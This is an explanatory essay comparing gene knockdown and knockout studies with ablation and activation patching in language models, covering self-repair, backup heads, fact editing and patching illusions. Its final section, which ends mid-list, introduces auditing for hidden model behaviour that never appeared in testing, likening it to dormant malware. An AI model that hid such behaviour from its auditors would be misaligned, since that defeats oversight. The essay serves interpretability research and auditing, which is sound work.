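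A less interesting explanation for such results is that morpholinos are toxic or also block other genes. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) note in *Genetic compensation* that researchers have proposed both explanations. Off-target effects are a serious possibility because many zebrafish mutants fail to reproduce the published effects of knockdowns. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* adds more examples, including *dpy30*, a gene whose knockdown disrupted blood formation but whose mutation did not.

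Biologists can distinguish between the two explanations by giving the morpholino to mutants. The mutants already lack a working version of the target, so if the morpholino harms them as much as it harms normal fish, the harm must come from something else. If it harms them less, at least part of the damage in normal fish came from losing the target, and the mutants compensate for that loss. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports this test for a gene involved in blood vessel growth. When both groups were injected with the morpholino, mutants grew significantly longer vessels than normal fish, as expected if mutants compensate for the missing gene.

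El-Brolosy and colleagues proposed in 2019 that this response can start when the cell destroys faulty RNA. Many mutations make a gene produce such RNA, and its destruction can lead the cell to activate related genes. A morpholino leaves the gene's sequence intact, which would explain why a knockdown does not normally start the process. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024) describes the mechanism for three zebrafish genes, but notes that compensation is inconsistent and that in some recent work it appeared in older mutants but not in younger ones.

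### When the tool affects something else

Knocking down the cancer gene MELK also had a clear effect while mutating it had none, but in this case the knockdown was misleading. *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* (2018) lists 33 articles that suggested MELK as a target for cancer drugs. Much of the evidence came from RNA interference (RNAi), a knockdown method that makes cells destroy the RNA copies of a chosen gene. When researchers used RNAi against MELK, cancer cells multiplied more slowly. A drug called OTS167, which blocks the MELK protein, had a similar effect and had reached four clinical trials.

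In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017), Lin, Giuliano and colleagues used CRISPR to disable a gene called MELK. This method uses a short piece of RNA, the guide, to direct a cutting enzyme called Cas9 to a chosen gene. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which breaks the gene. The researchers made seven guides for different parts of MELK and three control guides for a stretch of DNA that cells do not need. In a melanoma cell line, the population doubled every 16.8 hours on average with the MELK guides and every 16.9 hours with the control guides.

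The cells might have adapted while the mutant populations were growing, so the researchers also ran a faster test. They put guides into only some of the cells in a dish, marked those cells with a fluorescent protein, and tracked their share of the population from the beginning. In seven breast cancer cell lines, guides against two essential genes reduced the marked cells' share by a factor of 5 to 100. No MELK guide reduced it by more than a factor of 2.5, and the control guides often had just as large an effect. Six lines from other cancers gave similar results. The drop caused by the essential-gene guides showed that the test could detect a necessary gene. Without that comparison, the lack of an effect from the MELK guides could have meant that the guides were not working.

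Lin and colleagues then gave OTS167 to cells with disrupted MELK. If the drug worked by blocking MELK, these cells should have resisted it, as the zebrafish mutants partly resisted the morpholino, but they did not. In one breast cancer line, it took an average of 11 nanomolar of the drug to halve the growth of cells with disrupted MELK, and 10 to halve that of control cells. The drug must therefore stop cancer cells in some other way, perhaps by blocking other proteins involved in cell division.

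Each kind of evidence in the earlier studies had its own weakness, although the studies seemed to support one another. RNAi often reduces the activity of unintended genes, especially those involved in cell division. Lin and colleagues cite a screen in which all 34 of the top RNAi reagents had reduced the activity of the same unintended gene. MELK's high activity in tumours was also weak evidence. *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required* (2018), a follow-up from the same laboratory, found that the gene is active in tumours whose cells are dividing but is not necessary for their growth.

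The experiments overturned the claim that cancer cells generally depend on MELK, but a narrower claim may still be true. According to *The role of MELK in cancer* (2026), reducing MELK made little difference to certain breast cancer cells in crowded dishes, but it made them much less able to form colonies when researchers spread them thinly. Lin and colleagues had also not ruled out that MELK matters for tumours growing in the body.

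A precise deletion can mislead as well. Yeast without the gene *YDL023* grows poorly in concentrated solutions, but *YDL023* overlaps another gene, *GPD1*, which yeast needs to make glycerol in those conditions. Giaever and colleagues concluded that deleting *YDL023* probably slowed growth by disrupting *GPD1*. The result for one of their ten new galactose genes probably has a similar explanation. Their screen also missed some genes. The salt test did not include the genes for yeast's main sodium-removing pumps, because they are so alike that the team's software could not design a separate deletion for each.

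### Screening thousands of genes at once

A pooled CRISPR screen applies the same kind of competition test to thousands of genes. It usually has four steps.

1. Researchers make a library of guides, often with several for each gene, and add control guides that target nothing.
2. They use a virus to carry the guides into a large population of cells, at a dose low enough that few cells receive more than one.
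3. They let the cells grow, or expose them to a drug or some other challenge.
4. They sequence the guides in the surviving cells and compare how common each one is with how common it was at the start.

If a guide's share of the population goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a simple score for it is $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$. A guide that starts in one cell in 10,000 and ends in one in 80,000 scores −3, because its share has halved three times.

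Using several guides per gene helps expose off-target effects, since different guides are unlikely to hit the same wrong gene. Repeating the experiment helps rule out chance results but not off-target effects, because a guide that cuts the wrong gene will probably do so every time.

Researchers also have to account for the number of tests they run. If they test 10,000 genes that do nothing and accept a 5% chance of error for each, they will report about 500 effects that do not exist. They therefore usually limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those they report. At a rate of 5%, a list of 400 genes should contain about 20 mistakes.

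Growth is a crude measure, however. *mSphere of Influence* quotes an adage among geneticists that "you get what you screen for." Two guides may slow growth equally, one by damaging protein production and the other by damaging the energy supply, and the counts would not show the difference.

### Reading the whole cell

Perturb-seq is a pooled screen that measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) used it to target all 9,866 active genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. To knock down each gene, they used guides to direct a form of Cas9 that reduces the gene's activity but cannot cut DNA. Each cell was meant to receive two guides for the same gene.

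Eight days later, the researchers separated the cells into droplets and sequenced the RNA from each cell, which identified its guides and measured its gene activity. Together with two smaller screens, the experiment produced more than 2.5 million usable cells, with a median of over 100 for each target. The data also showed that the knockdowns in K562 cells typically reduced the target gene's activity by 85.5%.

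The researchers counted a knockdown as having an effect if its cells were unlikely to be a random sample of the control cells. By this test, 2,987 of 9,608 knockdowns (31.1%) changed overall gene activity. Of the 585 control guides, which target no gene, 11 also passed the test, a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. At that rate, about 181 knockdowns would have passed even if none had an effect, so chance should account for no more than about 6% of the 2,987. This estimate does not cover knockdowns that affect the wrong gene, and about 7.5% of knockdowns also reduced the activity of a neighbouring gene. The 31.1% is probably too low, because some knockdowns were weak.

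The richer measurements revealed effects that a growth screen would have missed. Among the knockdowns that changed gene activity, 771 had a negligible effect on growth. The measurements also helped identify what genes do. Replogle and colleagues chose ten poorly understood genes whose knockdowns had effects resembling those of knocking down genes involved in making ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. In separate experiments, nine of the ten proved to matter for ribosome production. These experiments provide much stronger evidence than the resemblance alone, because they tested a specific prediction with a different measurement.

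The results depended heavily on the type of cell, so a map of what genes do in one type is a rough guide to another. When the same genes were knocked down, the changes in gene activity had a median correlation of 0.50 between K562 cells after six days and after eight, but only 0.23 between K562 cells and a line of cells from the retina.

### Predicting untested combinations

Perturb-seq can cover every active gene in a cell line but nowhere near every combination, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the effects of the others. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven of these networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). They used data from other researchers, who had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs. They trained the networks on the results for all the single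 genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half.

The comparison was a formula with no training at all. If $y^{A}$ and $y^{B}$ are the measured gene activities after changing genes A and B separately, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells, the prediction for changing both is

$$\hat{y}^{AB} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\varnothing}.$$

The formula adds the two effects. Because the activities are logarithms, this is the same as multiplying the effects on the original scale, much as the yeast researchers multiply fitness. Every neural network had a substantially larger error than the formula.

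The formula cannot predict interactions because it assumes there are none, but the networks also predicted them poorly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, with a false discovery rate of 5%. No network identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two changes together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong. The test used only four datasets, all from cell lines that researchers treat as cancer cells or use as stand-ins for ordinary cells, so it does not show how well the models would do in other cells.

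Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, replied that such results come largely from how researchers score the models. They proposed using only scores that clearly separate a good prediction from a useless one, according to slides from EMBL (2025), the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Scoring can also make a model look better than it is. If most perturbations change cells in similar ways, a model can score well by predicting the average change every time. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as established prediction methods, and proposed scoring models on the effects specific to each perturbation.

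A larger comparison supports parts of both arguments. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. For single genes, predicted and observed activity usually correlated above 0.95, but this is weak evidence of accurate prediction because most genes barely change. The methods' ranking depended on the score, and one network, PerturbNet, was clearly the best at identifying which genes had changed. For pairs of genes, simple additive and linear methods often beat the networks when the effects of both single genes were known.

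Newer models have improved on this, but unevenly. The model in *OCCAM* (2026) beat the other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons when predicting the effects of perturbations across cell lines, but it led in only 5 once simple baselines were included. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a simple linear baseline still beat every neural network tested on data from Replogle's screen.

Predictions have improved most clearly for pairs of perturbations. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to represent how genes regulate one another. The model represents a perturbation as a change to that regulation and calculates the state in which the cell settles, so the joint effect of two perturbations can differ from the sum of their separate effects. On two datasets, it predicted gene activity more accurately than established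 methods for pairs that were absent from its training data, although a method that adds a learned correction to the sum of the separate effects came close on one dataset. The model improved most on simple addition for pairs with unexpected joint effects, and did not improve on it when one gene's effect largely explained the result. It can combine only perturbations that appeared in its training data, so it cannot predict the effect of a pair that includes a gene nobody has yet perturbed.

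## Does disabling parts of a neural network show what they do?

A cell can live without a gene, but when an investigator ablates part of a neural network, the later layers still need numbers from that part as input. The investigator has to supply those numbers, and the result depends partly on which ones they choose.

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For each fragment of text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this stream and adds to it through attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. At the end, the network turns the stream into a score for every possible next fragment. Because the outputs of the heads and MLPs add up, researchers can estimate how much each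 one contributed directly to a score.

### Filling the gap

The simplest choice is zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros. But if the output is normally around 5, zero is an extreme value and may disrupt the network more than a typical value would. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. This removes what is specific to the current input and keeps what is common to all of them, though perhaps no real input produces exactly that average. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input. That output is realistic, but the result varies with the input chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacements for each ablation in *The Hydra Effect* and found substantial differences between the results.

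In activation patching, the investigator chooses the other input deliberately. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The investigator records a component's activations on this prompt, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with those activations in place of the usual ones. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

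Patching can go in two directions. Denoising starts from a corrupted prompt and restores one component to its value on the correct prompt. Noising starts from the correct prompt and corrupts one component. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends noising for finding components that must be intact and denoising for finding those that can change the outcome on their own.

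These are different questions and can have very different answers. Let $Y(i, j)$ be the score for the correct answer when the model runs on input $i$ but one component has the value it takes on input $j$. With $a$ for the correct prompt and $a'$ for the corrupted one, the two measurements are

$$\text{denoising} = Y(a', a) - Y(a', a'), \qquad \text{noising} = Y(a, a) - Y(a, a').$$

Restoring a component and corrupting it change the score by equal amounts only if the component's effect does not depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Restoring one head improved the score by 2.58, but corrupting it reduced the score by only 0.29. The network could therefore do nearly as well without that head, even though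 the head could do much of the task alone.

The choice of prompts also matters. When the correct and corrupted prompts differed by a single word, the two methods ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On another task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Calling a head "important" therefore means little unless the investigator reports the method and the prompts.

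### What biologists cannot do

Once the investigator has chosen a replacement, the experiment is much cleaner than a gene knockout. Researchers can copy the model, read every activation and undo any change. McGrath and colleagues point out that they also know exactly how every part of a network feeds into every other and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. An ablation directly changes only the selected numbers, so it has no equivalent of the RNAi reagents that hit the wrong gene.

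Investigators can ablate one component while holding all later components at the values they had in the intact model. This separates the component's direct effect on the answer from its effects through other components. A biologist cannot delete one yeast gene and hold the other 6,000 at their previous activity.

McGrath and colleagues also mention that the main disadvantage is that the numbers inside a network have no obvious meaning. Even when researchers know exactly what they changed at one point, they still have to interpret how the rest of the network behaves afterwards.

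### When one head covers for another

Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the correct answer's score and head B adds 0.5. When an investigator removes A, B's contribution rises to 2.5.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.5, and would expect to lose 1.5 by removing both. The actual loss is 3.5. The difference,

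$$L_{AB} - (L_A + L_B) = 3.5 - (1.0 + 0.5) = 2.0,$$

is exactly the amount by which B increased its contribution. It is the same kind of comparison that yeast researchers make between double and single mutants. Adding is the natural choice here because the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so adding losses means multiplying odds.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define it as the change in the score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For head A, that is $-1.0 - (-3.0) = 2.0$. This definition lets them measure self-repair without knowing which component is responsible for it.

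The first well-documented case came from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues worked out how it does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They also found backup name movers, which normally do little of this copying but take it over if an investigator disables the main ones.

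Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the correct name led the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three main name movers reduced the lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses. The researchers also removed the main heads while freezing the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the lead by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response protects the answer, whereas a rise in their output alone could have been a side effect.

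The eight backups behave in different ways. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three backups had about the same effect as before. Another's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that had been harming the answer began to help it. The label "backup" came from a search that used groups of heads, and it covers several relationships.

Disabling every head in a model can do less damage than disabling only the heads in the relevant circuit (the set of components that together carry out the task). Disabling the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced the score by 4.75 on average, but disabling all 144 heads in the model reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is missing.

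### How general is self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. When they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. The late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less when an ablation had already lowered it. When the ablated layer was an attention layer in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

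Wang's team had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so might train the rest to compensate. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling because the network seems to use parameters to compensate for a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use. They guessed that training might occasionally break components, but did not test this.

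Rushing and Nanda then looked beyond factual prompts, ablating single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The models self-repaired after the ablation of many heads in the later layers, but usually only partly. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head. They concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

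Part of the effect, possibly 30%, has nothing to do with backups. Before calculating its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, $s$ is the original score of the correct answer, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the score changes by

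$$\Delta s = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)s + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Disabling the head then changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. This is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

The size of this effect depends on what the investigator substitutes for the disabled part's output. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a small model, on the words where it contributed most. The divisor shrank in every case with zero ablation, in 99% of cases with mean ablation and in 91% with resample ablation. Zero ablation of another head could raise the correct answer's score even when that head had been helping.

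### Compensation before the ablation

An ablation compares a network only with and without a component, so it cannot show whether a backup switches on when the main component fails or was already responding to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated these possibilities by changing a component gradually, much as a pharmacologist tests several doses of a drug.

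They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values and measured how other parts of the network responded. On their scale, a dose of $+1$ leaves a neuron at its normal value, $-1$ gives it the value it has on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the opposite statement's value minus the normal one, setting the neuron to $v$ amounts to a dose of

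$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and $\Delta$ is $-2$. On this scale, zero ablation, which sets the neuron to zero, is a dose of $-4$. The investigator meant to remove the signal but has pushed it far past the value for "false". Mean and resample ablation also deliver doses that the investigator did not choose, and these vary between pairs of statements.

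Within the range from $-1$ to $+1$, the contribution of most of the other parts followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the part's contribution at dose 0 and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their support for the verdict grew as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts counterweights.

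Head B from the table illustrates the difference between a counterweight and a switch. If B acts as a counterweight, and its contribution rises in a straight line from 0.5 when A's signal is normal ($\lambda = 1$) to 2.5 when that signal is gone ($\lambda = 0$), then its contribution is $E(\lambda) = 2.5 - 2\lambda$. At half strength, B should contribute 1.5. A switch might stay at 0.5 until A's signal had almost disappeared. The researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then used them to predict the results at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The typical error was 9% of a part's full range, which favours a gradual response over a switch.

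A component can therefore look inactive in the intact model because its own contribution and its response to the main signal happen to cancel. On this view, the ablation only reveals an existing relationship, and Gong's "dormant" backups may not be fully dormant. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

The evidence is still narrow because it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose which parts to test because the words those parts promote or suppress were recognisably about truth. The response also levelled off at more extreme doses. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this one mechanism explains self-repair in general, but they would need to show this on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found a lot of variation.

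Whichever account is right, self-repair differs from compensation in a cell. A cell that compensates for a missing gene changes the activity of other genes, and so what it produces. An ablation does not change a network's weights, and nothing in the network detects the damage. The later components apply the same arithmetic to different numbers while the network calculates a single answer, and the effect ends with the ablation. Training the network further after an ablation would be closer to what a cell does. The difference is useful to auditors because they can measure the response at several doses, or block it by freezing the later components, with a precision that biologists can rarely match.

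### Finding a fact and changing it

One reason to find the components behind a behaviour is to change that behaviour. If patching shows that a layer holds a fact, that layer seems the obvious place to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate a fact in the model. They first added random noise to the subject of a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They changed facts with ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights of one MLP layer, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of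 a chosen false answer.

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing had the largest effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$) at the layer that ROME uses by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. These high scores are also the important finding, because they show that an edit can succeed in almost any layer.

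The researchers tried changing the editing task to find a connection between editing success and the tracing result. They found one when they made the task as similar as possible to tracing, using the same noisy prompts, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

Tracing identifies activations that can restore a model's answer, while an edit only has to override that answer. Biologists can rescue zebrafish that lack *smyd1b* by raising the activity of *smyd1a*, but this does not show that *smyd1a* normally performs the function of *smyd1b*. An auditor who removes a harmful behaviour by editing one layer likewise has not shown that the behaviour came from that layer.

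### An effect through an unused pathway

Whole layers and heads are coarse units, so researchers often patch along a single direction in a component's activations. Distributed alignment search can find such a direction by training it until patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues showed how this search can succeed for the wrong reason.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, $x$, to its output through three internal units:

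$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes information from the input to the output.

Suppose an investigator runs the network on 1, which gives activations $(1, 0, 1)$, and patches in activations from a run on 5, which are $(5, 0, 5)$. They patch along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. This moves part of the first unit's difference between the runs into the second unit, so the patched activations become $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if they had patched the third unit. The patch has opened a path that the network never uses, but the investigator might conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

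Something similar happened in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer that Wang's team had found to contribute little. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead, while patching the entire layer increased the lead by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output should make no difference to a genuine pathway, but it reduced the effect to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

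Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can also reject real pathways. They applied it to the third unit in the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that unit should give 5, but it gave only 1.8 after they removed the part of its direction that cannot affect the output. They also noted that patches in the MLP layers had changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, and took this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each removed half the lead would together reverse it.

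Wu and colleagues' example weakens the check, but it does not explain why one direction in a layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?* They proved that if an investigator splits a set of activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. If one part moves the answer by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the remaining parts must move it back by about 2. A large effect may therefore mean only that the search has separated one part from others that normally cancel its effect.

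They found that the training goal causes much of the excess, because the usual search keeps rewarding a stronger effect. On film reviews, it found a direction in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole final state. When the researchers changed only the goal, so that the search aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole state, the result came close to that effect in tests across fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of replacing the whole state as a reference. This takes little work and would have immediately flagged the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer.

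Unused pathways may also explain part of Hase's result. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. An edit could therefore work by opening an unused path in a layer that never held the fact. Concluding from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact would then be a mistake, like concluding that the drug killed cancer cells by acting on MELK when it also killed cells without MELK.

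### Screening a whole model

Researchers who do not know where to look can test every component, as biologists do in a CRISPR screen. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, starts from a graph of the connections between components and removes the connections whose loss hardly changes the model's behaviour. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) contrasts ACDC with edge attribution patching, which ranks connections by their estimated effects instead of testing each one.

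The estimates use a gradient, the slope that describes how the score responds to a tiny change in each activation. If patching would change an activation from $a$ to $a'$, the estimated change in the score is

$$\Delta Y \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every component, so the investigator can avoid thousands of separate runs. But the slope describes only small changes around the current state, so the estimate will be wrong if the score responds very differently to a larger change.

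Gong and colleagues tested how well ablation and gradient methods find the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small. They measured how often each method ranked a backup head above another head, where guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and three gradient methods scored between 0.58 and 0.67. When the researchers instead measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the main name movers were removed, the score was 0.94.

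A gradient estimate that also compared the model before and after the removal did about as well, so crude approximation was not the main problem. The weaker methods examined only the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable in the intact model from a component that does nothing, so even a perfect screen that tests one component at a time could miss it.

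The method works only if the investigator already knows the main components. It also performed less well in other tests. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected always beat random heads but beat the next most obvious candidates in only five.

Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used in 2025 to study a production model, work at a finer scale. Researchers first build a substitute for part of the network out of learned features, each meant to correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role. They then trace how the features influence one another and the answer for a single prompt. Because the graph describes the substitute, researchers have to test the main influences it shows by intervening on the original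 model. The graph also covers only one undisturbed run, so it may well omit a component that matters only after another has failed.

Testing combinations soon becomes impractical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable. A million features form

$$\frac{10^6(10^6 - 1)}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{11}$$

pairs, or about 500 billion. At a thousand tests a second, a single prompt would take about 16 years. Yeast researchers managed to test most of their 18 million pairs, but this is nearly 28,000 times as many.

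Sampling some of the pairs may help. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a model trained to predict the effects of untested ablations in a small artificial system with known relationships between its parts. When the model learned from 56 pairwise ablations instead of 4, its average error fell from 0.034 to 0.015. It reliably identified parts that could replace each other, but not parts that worked only in combination. The second kind could matter a great deal in an audit, because a hidden behaviour may need several conditions at once.

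### What counts as one part?

Yeast researchers share a list of about 6,000 genes. The boundaries between genes are imperfect, as the overlap between *YDL023* and *GPD1* showed, but two laboratories that delete the same gene are doing much the same experiment. Neural networks have no such list. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, Gong and colleagues ablated heads, and Ahmad and colleagues changed single neurons and directions calculated from the weights.

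Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less natural as units than they seem. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a main assumption of mechanistic research is that the basic units are features, which need not correspond to individual neurons. Researchers usually find features by training another network on the model's activations, and they decide in advance how many to look for. A screen of features therefore tests units that partly reflect the researchers' choices.

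Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the three-unit network's internal coordinates can make the "false" direction carry the signal without changing any output. Nothing in the layer's arithmetic makes one description more correct than the other. Makelov and colleagues argue that real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. Wu and colleagues consider it normal for the same calculation in such networks to have more than one valid description.

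The choice of unit also affects how much self-repair an investigator sees. If two heads can take over for each other, the investigator sees compensation after ablating one, but an ordinary loss of function after ablating both as a single unit. An auditor can choose units to suit the question, but has to allow that a different choice might have given a different answer.

### Controls, repeats and doses

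Biologists learned to distrust screens without controls, and some model researchers now use similar methods. One is the null model, a comparison with the result expected if the hypothesis were false. Removing any important heads will disturb a network, so Gong and colleagues tested whether removing the name movers had a distinct effect. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at similar depths, and kept the 16 closest matches. These sets are a much stricter control than arbitrary random sets, which might do no damage at all. Removing them instead of the name movers gave a score of 0.40 for finding the backups, which is worse than guessing.

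*A Path Already Walked*, a position paper, argues that model researchers should borrow more null models from network neuroscience, where researchers have spent two decades developing them for maps of brain connections. The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so it doesn't show which null models would work on them.

Correcting for the number of tests matters more as the units become smaller and more numerous. Ahmad and colleagues limited the false discovery rate to 5% and included, as controls, components that their intervention could not affect, much as biologists include guides that target nothing.

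Repeating an experiment on the same model and prompt with the randomness switched off gives the same numbers, so it provides no new evidence. A useful replication changes the prompts, the replacement values or the model. Researchers do this to some extent. Gong and colleagues used four sets of prompts and eight further models, and Ahmad and colleagues used four families of models. But much of the detailed evidence about backups still comes from one task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, because researchers have mapped few other circuits so thoroughly by hand.

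Artificial test cases can only partly substitute for real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, the components did not interact measurably with the rest of the network, so a method could do well on these without having to handle the interactions that make real models difficult to analyze.

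Dose series are still the least common of these practices, although they are far easier to run on a model than on a cell. Most studies compare a component's normal value with one replacement. Testing a few intermediate values would show whether the response is gradual or sudden, and whether the replacement lies outside the component's normal range. Biologists can also compare a new deletion with a shared map of interactions between genes. To build a similar map, model researchers would first have to agree on what its rows and columns should be.

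## Can behaviour that never appeared in testing be found by searching inside?

To ablate the parts behind a behaviour, an investigator must first produce that behaviour, but auditors also worry about behaviour that none of their tests has produced. Malware analysts have the same problem with a bot that never receives the command to attack. The attack code is in the file but doesn't appear in the sandbox log. An analyst may still recognise it if the same code has already run in another program.

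### From an action to its code

*Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2010) describes REANIMATOR, a system that automates this. In the paper's terms, which are borrowed from biology, a phenotype is an observable behaviour, such as sending spam, and its genotype is the code responsible. The system works in six steps.

1. It runs a sample in a sandbox and compares the log with hand-written descriptions of nine malicious behaviours. Outgoing mail counts as spam, for instance, because the sandbox has no user who could have sent it.
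2. It finds the system calls that carried out the behaviour. It then follows the data backwards to the instructions that prepared it, and forwards to the instructions that used the results.
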